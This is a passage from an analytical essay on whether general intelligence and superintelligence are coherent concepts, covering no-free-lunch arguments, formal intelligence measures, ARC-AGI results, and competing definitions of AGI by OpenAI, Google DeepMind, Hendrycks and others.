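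Aaronson's argument about physics is better. If we could recognise a superintelligence, the remaining question is whether one could exist, and he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit of intelligence. The width of the birth canal and the supply of energy restricted their size, and evolution didn't select them for skill at algebraic number theory. He imagines a machine that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

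Aaronson also imagines someone in the nineteenth century hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations. That person could reasonably ask what these tasks had in common and why anyone would put them in a single machine. It turned out that a machine able to run any program can do all of them. Abilities that look unrelated may therefore share a basis that nobody has thought of yet.

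Pinker expected progress to come from engineering directed at one problem at a time, as with self-driving cars, and driverless taxis did need a great deal of such engineering. Language models have developed differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that both solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed. That is some evidence that different abilities have a common basis, at least in this kind of machine. But the same model did badly at simple puzzle games until OpenAI changed how it kept track of its earlier reasoning, so its abilities don't all improve together.

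### Why nothing succeeds at every possible problem

A more mathematical objection to general intelligence relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster who has seen two days must predict the third. One forecaster always predicts the same weather as the day before, and another always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible three-day histories, and the table shows which forecaster is right in each.

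| First two days | Third day sunny | Third day rainy |
|---|---|---|
| sun, sun | "same" | "opposite" |
| sun, rain | "opposite" | "same" |
| rain, sun | "same" | "opposite" |
| rain, rain | "opposite" | "same" |

Both forecasters are right in four of the eight histories. The same is true of every other forecaster, however clever, because any two given days can be followed by two possible third days, and a prediction matches only one of them. If every history counts equally, no forecaster can do better than guessing by coin flip.

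In real weather, some histories are more likely than others. Suppose each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Three sunny days in a row then have a probability of $0.5\times0.8\times0.8=0.32$, while two sunny days followed by rain have a probability of only 0.08. The forecaster who predicts the same weather as the day before is right 80% of the time, and the one who predicts the opposite is right 20% of the time.

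The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats chance across all possible problems, but not one that does very well on problems with some structure. This limit matters little, because most possible problems have no pattern to find. For example, there are $2^{100}$ possible weather records for a hundred days, and nearly all look like a series of coin tosses.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet making much the same point. The theorem gives every problem equal weight, but our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is "a specialized environment". Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Max Tegmark and others, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics favours simple patterns. For instance, objects mostly affect what is near them, and a network can exploit this.

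Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by storing many algorithms and choosing the right one for each problem. This doesn't work, because the algorithms and the rule for choosing among them form one larger algorithm, which is also right in only four of the eight histories. The strategy may still be excellent in a world with patterns.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

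In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples was chess, which he said "we suck" at because we can't remember enough positions to search through them as a computer does.

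LeCun had held this view for years. Yampolskiy quotes his thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnects them in a random but fixed order, so the brain still receives all the same information. LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. At an earlier talk in Paris, reported in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta therefore preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence", whose initials he pronounced like the French word for "friend".

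Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747, even if people play chess imperfectly.

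LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. We feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

A human brain can indeed handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A rule that takes a hundred yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no must give an answer for each of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) ways the facts can combine, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ such rules. A brain that could store $10^{15}$ bits could be in at most $2^{10^{15}}$ different states, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of those rules. But the same is true of any computer we could build. If "general" means able to handle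 most possible problems, nothing is general, and we can't use the word to distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

Hassabis's use of the word has the opposite fault. It relies on what someone could compute in theory, which is a poor guide to what they can learn to do. Given unlimited time and paper, a patient person could work out how the surgeon had rearranged the optic nerve and reconstruct each image by hand, but that would be very different from seeing.

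The useful meaning lies between these extremes. People can learn law, carpentry and Portuguese, but no chess program can learn any of them. LeCun doesn't deny this, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can learn "a wide range of incredible things".

They go further than LeCun's remark about a bad name and say that definitions of AGI based on human abilities aren't "internally consistent", because such definitions call something "general" that isn't. This shows at most that the name is misleading. Guinea pigs exist even though they aren't pigs and don't come from Guinea.

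Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. The researchers would measure it by how fast a system learns. This goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI, which makes it a striking reply to people who find superintelligence incoherent. LeCun rejects the phrase "general intelligence" but still hopes for a machine that exceeds us at everything we do.

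The proposal also has some of the same problems as the definitions it is meant to replace. The tasks covered by "any task humans can do" are as hard to list as before, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open which further tasks count as useful. Speed of learning doesn't provide a single scale either. One system might master chemistry in an hour and cooking in a year, while another takes a month over each. Which one learns faster overall depends on how much cooking matters compared with chemistry.

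They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones given the same energy and computing power. For example, a system that only predicts the shapes of proteins should do this better than one that must also fold laundry, unless the second contains a specialist part for each job. This sounds plausible, although they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share some structure. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not every specialised machine. It could play worse chess than the best chess program and still beat every human player.

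### Two formulas for intelligence

The best way to show that intelligence comes in amounts would be to say how to measure it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence.
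- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a market, which responds to actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

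The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of $1/1024$, and one whose shortest program is twenty bits long has a weight of about a millionth. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes equal weights, so it doesn't apply here, and some agents score higher than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition because no finite system could do well in so many environments. But the formula doesn't require a minimum score. An agent that does well in only a few environments still has a score, just as a tortoise has a speed even though it will never reach the speed of light.

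More seriously, nobody can calculate the score. No program can find $K$ for every environment, because it would have to determine which shorter programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no program can always do this. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning their definition into a practical test would take further work.

The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure $K$. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the maze takes one bit to describe and the market three, the weights are $1/2$ and $1/8$, and A wins by 0.46 to 0.36. In a language where the market takes one bit and the maze three, B wins by 0.51 to 0.16. This is a serious problem for the full formula too. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can bring any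 agent that a computer could run close to the maximum score.

Chollet's definition measures learning instead of performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. Two students may reach the same level at chess, but if one needed a hundred games and the other ten thousand, the first is better at learning it. Without its various weights, his formula amounts to an average over tasks of

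$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

where a task is difficult to generalise if new cases differ a lot from those the learner has practised. A chess program whose makers gave it a book of openings gets less credit than one that discovered them.

Someone still has to choose the range of tasks. Chollet chose tasks that suit people, and accepted that this makes human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. Prior knowledge is also very hard to estimate for a language model trained on much of the internet.

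He tries to put the idea into practice with his ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), ARC-AGI-3 places the solver in interactive environments without stating any rules or goal. When this version came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%, while people could solve every environment.

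Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes other results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests. The model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory.

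The harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for an earlier model with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. In July, OpenAI had found that two settings, one of which preserved the model's earlier reasoning, tripled GPT-5.6's score.

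The conclusion in the title of Ana Maria Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) seems too strong, because the harness can't solve a puzzle by itself, and a person who kept forgetting the last few minutes would do badly too. But somebody has to decide whether the memory software is part of the system being measured, and that decision changes the score by more than 35 points.

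A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. On every task, GPT-6.2 Astra and other models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Either learning new puzzle games is a smaller part of general intelligence than the test's name suggests, or general intelligence is not a single thing that the test could measure.

### Exceeding people without a single scale

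In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no single measure of intelligence could work. They accept that intelligence is the use of information to achieve goals, and that it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. But there are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weigh them. One reasonable model might therefore give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable model a very different number.

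If they are right, it makes no sense to ask exactly how intelligent a machine is. It can still make sense to say that a machine exceeds people. Let $h_i$ be the best human result at task $i$, and $a_i$ the machine's result. The machine exceeds people if

$$a_i\ge h_i\ \text{for every task } i,\quad\text{and}\quad a_j>h_j\ \text{for at least one task } j$$

Nobody has to compare one task with another to apply this. The following table uses invented scores out of ten.

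| | Translation | Diagnosis | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Machine B | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the tasks count equally, machine B beats the human results by 25 to 24. If driving counts double, B loses by 30 to 33. People could therefore keep disagreeing about whether B is more intelligent than we are. But machine A comes out ahead with any positive weights. Similarly, a man who could do everything other people can, and also fly, would be more powerful than they are, whether or not "superpower" named one thing.

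This comparison works only for a limited list of tasks. For any agent, one can invent an environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes any other, such as a quiz that gives a prize for getting seven times eight wrong. Leike and Hutter proved that, for this reason, no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. The list must contain only tasks that somebody cares about, which is why Bostrom's later definition refers to "domains of interest".

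It is also a demanding comparison, since a machine with even one weakness fails it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such weaknesses to persist, because machines designed differently from us will fail in different places. They call this "strange intelligence". For example, a network may confuse two pictures that look completely different to us, because it responds to features we can't see. People have blind spots too, but nobody takes optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a machine can make odd mistakes and still be intelligent, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it can do anything else.

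In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. Using a trick that another program had discovered, he slowly surrounded a group of the machine's stones while making moves elsewhere as a distraction. A human opponent would easily have noticed. So even at Go alone, a machine can be far better than people overall and worse in one situation.

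But the prediction that people will keep some advantages doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. A machine with a strange pattern of strengths could improve until it surpassed the best people even at its weakest ability. Whether that will happen is an engineering question, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that a general superintelligence is less likely than a system with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

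### A contradiction from game theory

The only formal proof discussed here that superhuman AGI cannot exist is based on a definition of this "never worse, sometimes better" kind. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human does not outperform it in any game, and experts never judge its strategy to be below average for human players. The players swap roles and repeat each game, so neither benefits from going first.

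Ismail then makes three assumptions about the human. "Access" means the human can read the machine's program and so knows its strategy. "Rationality" means the human always chooses the best reply to that strategy. "Freedom of the Mind" means the machine can't copy the human's brain to predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. In a simple version with ten turns, whoever stops at turn $t$ gets $t+1$ points, and the other player gets $t-1$. If neither player stops, the player who moved last gets 10 and the other gets 12.

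At turn ten, it is better to stop and get 11 points than to continue and get 10. The player at turn nine can foresee this, so they prefer stopping for 10 points to continuing and getting 9. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so if both players reason this way, the game ends immediately, and one player gets 2 points while the other gets none. Real people usually continue for a while in games like this, and most of them get much more.

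If the machine stops at its first opportunity, it earns far less than ordinary people do, so experts judge it below average and it isn't superhuman. If it plans to continue until turn eight, the human, who has read the plan, stops at turn seven and gets 8 points to the machine's 6. The human can do the same after they swap roles. Ismail argues that the machine can't avoid this by choosing at random, because it must continue fairly often to avoid being below average, and the human can work out the best reply to its probabilities. In each case the machine fails to meet the definition, so no superhuman AGI exists.

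Ismail points out that the contradiction disappears if any one of the three assumptions about the human is false. The assumption of access is the most important, because it lets one player see the other's plans but not the reverse. A poker champion whose opponent could see her cards might easily lose to an amateur, and nobody would question her skill. If we replaced the machine with a second person whose plans the first could read, the same steps would prove that no human player could meet the definition either.

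Ismail also assumes that the human, who has inside information, is rational. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the human must reason perfectly to find the best reply in every game, including chess. People have been able to download the code of the strongest chess programs for years, but they still lose to them because they can't do the calculations needed to exploit it.

The condition about average strategies matters too. A machine that always stopped at its first opportunity would get 2 points to the human's 0 when it moved first and, against the human's best reply, 0 to 2 when it moved second, so the human would not outperform it overall. In this game, the definition requires a machine both to cooperate as people do and never to let anyone take advantage of it, which is impossible against someone who can read its mind. Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't require either.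 Ismail uses the result mainly to support two policies, open access to AI research and strict limits on copying human brains. The result supports those policies better than it supports the claim that AGI is incoherent.

### Whether "any task a human can do" has limits

All these comparisons assume a list of tasks. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu argued in his online magazine, The Hinternet (2025), that no such list exists. He took AGI to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. His first example was Karakalpak, a language with about 870,000 speakers, mostly in Uzbekistan. In March 2025 ChatGPT was bad at analysing it and sometimes offered Turkish instead. By this definition, ChatGPT wasn't yet AGI, because people can speak Karakalpak.

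Smith-Ruiu expected AI to learn Karakalpak by 2027, but he thought the same problem would then arise with other ways of speaking. Karakalpak blends into neighbouring languages, and there may be a village where nobody can say whether the inhabitants speak it. Speaking as those villagers do is also a human task. In his view, Russian seems a more definite thing to know only because states and schools have standardised it with dictionaries and exams.

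Even smaller languages exist within a family or a couple. Smith-Ruiu imagines five-year-old twins who start calling cows "bows" because it makes their mother react, and a lover who murmurs "I'm cleepy" instead of "I'm sleepy". Nobody has named these activities or devised a test for them. Smith-Ruiu thinks most language is like this and that exchanging information is a late and specialised use of it. He concludes that people will either never have AGI or will announce it by deciding arbitrarily which human activities count.

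The village dialect doesn't support such a strong conclusion. We can say something true about every member of a group without being able to list the members. Nobody knows exactly where the Alps end, but every mountain in the Alps is lower than Everest. Similarly, a machine might be able to learn any dialect from a few hours of recordings, including dialects that have no name.

Smith-Ruiu considered this reply in a follow-up in The Hinternet and accepted that defenders of AGI should speak of a system that could *learn* any intellectual task, as a visiting linguist could learn the village's dialect. But he asked why they so rarely say this, and he suspects that the vaguer wording lets them think only of office work and forget, for example, a healer in Madagascar who performs a secret ritual. That may be true of some of them, but it criticizes their motives and does not refute the corrected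 definition.

Readers also pointed out that he had started with "intellectual tasks" and ended with any human activity at all. He admitted this and defended it, arguing that people don't really want to perform intellectual tasks, but to become famous, find a lover or prove a stepfather wrong. Even a boy who wins an adding contest, he argued, is full of nerves and joy. People often do have such motives, but someone can add correctly for any reason, so a test of addition doesn't need to measure motives.

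The private jokes are a better example, though perhaps not of what Smith-Ruiu intended. "I'm cleepy" has its effect because of who says it. A machine that whispered it would not be doing what the lover does, and neither would a brilliant stranger. Forgiving an old friend and consenting to one's own operation also depend on who does them. No amount of intelligence would let anyone else do these things, so a definition of general intelligence can reasonably leave them out. Smith-Ruiu is right that what remains is much less than everything human beings do, and that companies exaggerate when they promise a machine that can do it all.

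The comparison of human-level intelligence to the set of all sets also rests on the open-endedness of human abilities. According to the argument, people can think about how they think, and then think about that, so each list of their abilities makes a further ability possible. But a list can be endless without being contradictory, as the list of counting numbers is. Russell's paradox involves an actual contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. To produce a similar contradiction, the argument would need an ability that people have if and only if they lack it, and nobody has found one.

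Mathematicians avoided the paradox by requiring that they form a new set only from members of a set they already have. A set of the tasks that people care about can meet this requirement. We could start with everything that anyone has done up to today, which is a finite collection, and select whatever a stranger with enough skill could have done equally well.

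## How AGI is defined, and whether the definitions can be applied

Whether a machine counts as an AGI depends on which tasks it must do and how well. Companies and researchers have set very different requirements for both.

### Paid work, percentiles and ten abilities

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet this definition without being conscious or thinking as humans do.

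"Most" work is hard to define because work can be counted by hours or by pay. Suppose office work takes up 40% of working hours and earns 60% of all pay, and care work makes up the rest. A machine that outperforms people at all the office work but none of the care work does most work by pay but not by hours. "Economically valuable" suggests counting by pay, but the machine would make office work much cheaper. Care work might soon earn most of the pay, and the same machine would then no longer meet the definition.

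The meaning of "outperform" also depends on how often a machine may fail. According to 虎嗅's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a success rate of 50%, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who can easily check a result and try again might accept the lower rate, but a hospital would not. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a looser description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

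Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed scheme, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they judged systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They also rated breadth separately from performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists their thresholds. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The Go program AlphaGo counted as a "Virtuoso" narrow system. The chatbots of 2024 reached only the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", so by this scheme a weak form of AGI already existed.

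The word "most" is a problem here too. Suppose one system performs at the 95th percentile on six of ten tasks and at the 10th percentile on the other four. It is an Expert, because it reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks. Another system that performs at the 80th percentile on all ten is only Competent, although it seems more general. *Defining AI Agents* reports a related objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who thought the scheme was wrong to call every system either narrow or general and proposed five degrees of generality.

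Google DeepMind has since taken a different approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing machines with people on each. Many of the tests did not exist yet, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

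*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. To test reasoning, for example, a grader might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps and ask whether she is likely to know about the mould. To test memory storage, the grader might ask for an address mentioned earlier that day.

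Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, from 2023 and 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
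| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The mathematics tests stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already got all ten points. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten, so the score can measure how far a machine falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Other ways of combining the scores give very different results. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give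 it zero.

But the weights make no difference to which systems count as AGI. Let $s_i$ be the fraction of the available points that a system earns for ability $i$, and let the weights $w_i$ be any positive numbers that add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}w_is_i=1\quad\text{only if}\quad s_1=s_2=\dots=s_{10}=1$$

because no $s_i$ can be more than 1. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the statement that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, but it leaves the definition alone. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system with 90% overall and no lasting memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

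More seriously, the threshold excludes some people. A blind mathematician would lose most of the points for visual processing, and few sighted adults would earn every point. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. The tests are a sensible way to find what a machine lacks, but failing some of them doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence.

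Aguilera Briones credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can pick the tests a system happened to pass and then declare success. But the definition does not make clear whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it.

### What the definitions require of language

None of these definitions requires an AGI to do without language or to think thoughts that language can't express. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform people at work, much of which is reading, writing and talking. Morris and colleagues left open how a machine reaches its results, so it could reason in English or in numerical states. Later researchers at Google DeepMind include producing text and speech among the abilities to test.

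The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to requiring language. Ten of the hundred points are for reading and writing, and another seven are for recognising speech and speaking naturally. A machine with no language would lose all seventeen points, so it could not count as an AGI.

These definitions weaken the contradiction argument, which needs the premise that an AGI by definition transcends reasoning with language. If "transcend" means "do without", the ten-ability definition makes the premise false. If it means "exceed in degree", OpenAI's definition may support the premise, but no contradiction follows. Someone can therefore believe that intelligence consists in reasoning with language and consistently accept any of these definitions. This supports the complaint that the argument attacks a straw man.

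The same is true of superintelligence, for which Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition. The critic can object that a machine might pass every language test without really reasoning in language, but that would be a flaw in the tests, which better tests might fix.

Some researchers think that AGI arrived a few years ago and that language made it possible. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability.

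### One machine under several definitions

Suppose a hypothetical system called Lemma can prove research-level theorems and performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on any mental task it can finish in one session. But it remembers nothing from one session to the next.

On the ten-ability test, Lemma scores zero for memory storage, which limits its total to 90%, so it isn't an AGI. Its theorems can't make up the difference, because mathematics is worth at most ten points. Lemma also falls short in Google DeepMind's newer framework, which treats learning and memory as separate faculties and says an AGI should match people on both.

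In the 2023 scheme, Lemma is an Expert AGI if most tasks fit into one session. But Morris and colleagues counted learning new skills as part of generality without settling how long a system has to retain them. Lemma could learn a new card game and play it well all afternoon, then need to learn it again the next day.

Whether Lemma meets OpenAI's definition depends on the economy. It could complete a tax return in an afternoon, but a teacher has to remember which pupil was struggling with fractions last week. Lemma qualifies if tasks like the tax return make up most of the value of work in the economy.

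| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Does Lemma meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than people at most of it | Only if most of that work fits into single sessions |
| *Levels of AGI* | Performance across tasks | Several, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" | Probably, as an "Expert" |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Ten faculties | Human performance on each | No |
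| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | Full marks on all of them | No |

Engineers could make up for the weakness by having Lemma write notes at the end of each session and read them at the start of the next. Lemma might then be able to do the teacher's job. Morris and colleagues would treat the notes as equivalent to a memory if the results were as good. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They argue that feeding a model long records takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

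That is a reasonable prediction about engineering, but it can't justify excluding notes by definition. If the notes worked over many weeks, Lemma would remember the pupil, and people also rely on diaries and files. The disagreement is about whether AGI is defined by results or by certain abilities inside the machine.

### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that it does. They started from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They tried to work out what the concept covers from real and imaginary cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", rather than stipulate a definition.

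Three cases help separate what general intelligence requires from what merely accompanies it in people. Einstein was generally intelligent but hadn't mastered every subject, so general intelligence can't require that. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, so a body isn't necessary. The Oracle of Delphi, if we imagine that its answers were accurate, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model needn't set its own goals to be generally intelligent.

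Chen and colleagues look for evidence of general intelligence as we do with other people, through conversation and problem-solving. Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in the University of California's account of the article. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, which is as much as we expect of any human being. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is some evidence about the third.

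Many philosophers disagreed. In comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected that performance can't define intelligence. A machine could do nothing but look up replies in a table that contains a good reply to every possible message. It would do as well as a person at any task involving a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be impossibly large, since a keyboard with 30 characters allows about $10^{1477}$ different messages of 1,000 characters. Maudlin accepts this but thinks his point about the concept stands.

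It does stand, and it applies equally to the definitions by OpenAI and by Morris and colleagues, which depend entirely on results. But it is little help in judging actual models. A language model has far too few adjustable numbers to store a reply to every possible message, so it must have some way of working out replies to messages nobody has sent before. Maudlin responds that language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

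His argument about evidence is better. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, good conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine built to converse than in a person. This is a good reason to be suspicious of fluent talk, but a weaker reason to be suspicious of a new proof, because there was no human proof to imitate.

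Daniel Story pointed out an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence. They define it by what people can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve movement, they call this an anthropocentric bias. Story argues that if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks people do, the alien on the radio may be intelligent but doesn't meet the definition. The easiest fix is to exclude physical skills explicitly, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

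Will Conner noticed a similar shift from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". We might call the alien or the oracle intelligent without deciding that it is *generally* intelligent. Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence also requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and thinks the oracle example is too quick a way to dismiss this requirement. The objection seems right, because the example relies only on an intuition, and people who disagree about agency will have different intuitions about the oracle. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people now expect something called AGI to replace workers or transform the economy, but a human-level general intelligence might do neither.

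Lemma would do well by the standards of the *Nature* article. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared the way language models forget earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe gaps in memory. Few employers would hire someone with the syndrome as a lawyer, but Duffy doesn't think such patients lack general intelligence, and he is probably right.

Company leaders made the same claim in September 2026 with less argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the AGI era and said "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, test or threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a test of very hard mathematics, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI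 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office work. The second score makes it hard to argue that the model meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, though a fair comparison would also need people's scores on the same tasks.

### Whether a concept needs a sharp boundary

In a December 2025 paper, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued that the concept of AGI is incoherent because nobody can state the threshold at which AI becomes AGI. His objection is that the term is vague, not that it contradicts itself, and many vague words are useful. For example, nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but we can still tell that a four-year-old isn't an adult and a forty-year-old is.

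Chen and colleagues make this reply for general intelligence, saying that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but that people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly lack it. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, acknowledges that it has no formal definition. It instead tries to explain how people can build skyscrapers and moon rockets. It argues that evolution can't have given us those skills directly, because our ancestors never encountered either, so we must have a more general ability to acquire new skills.

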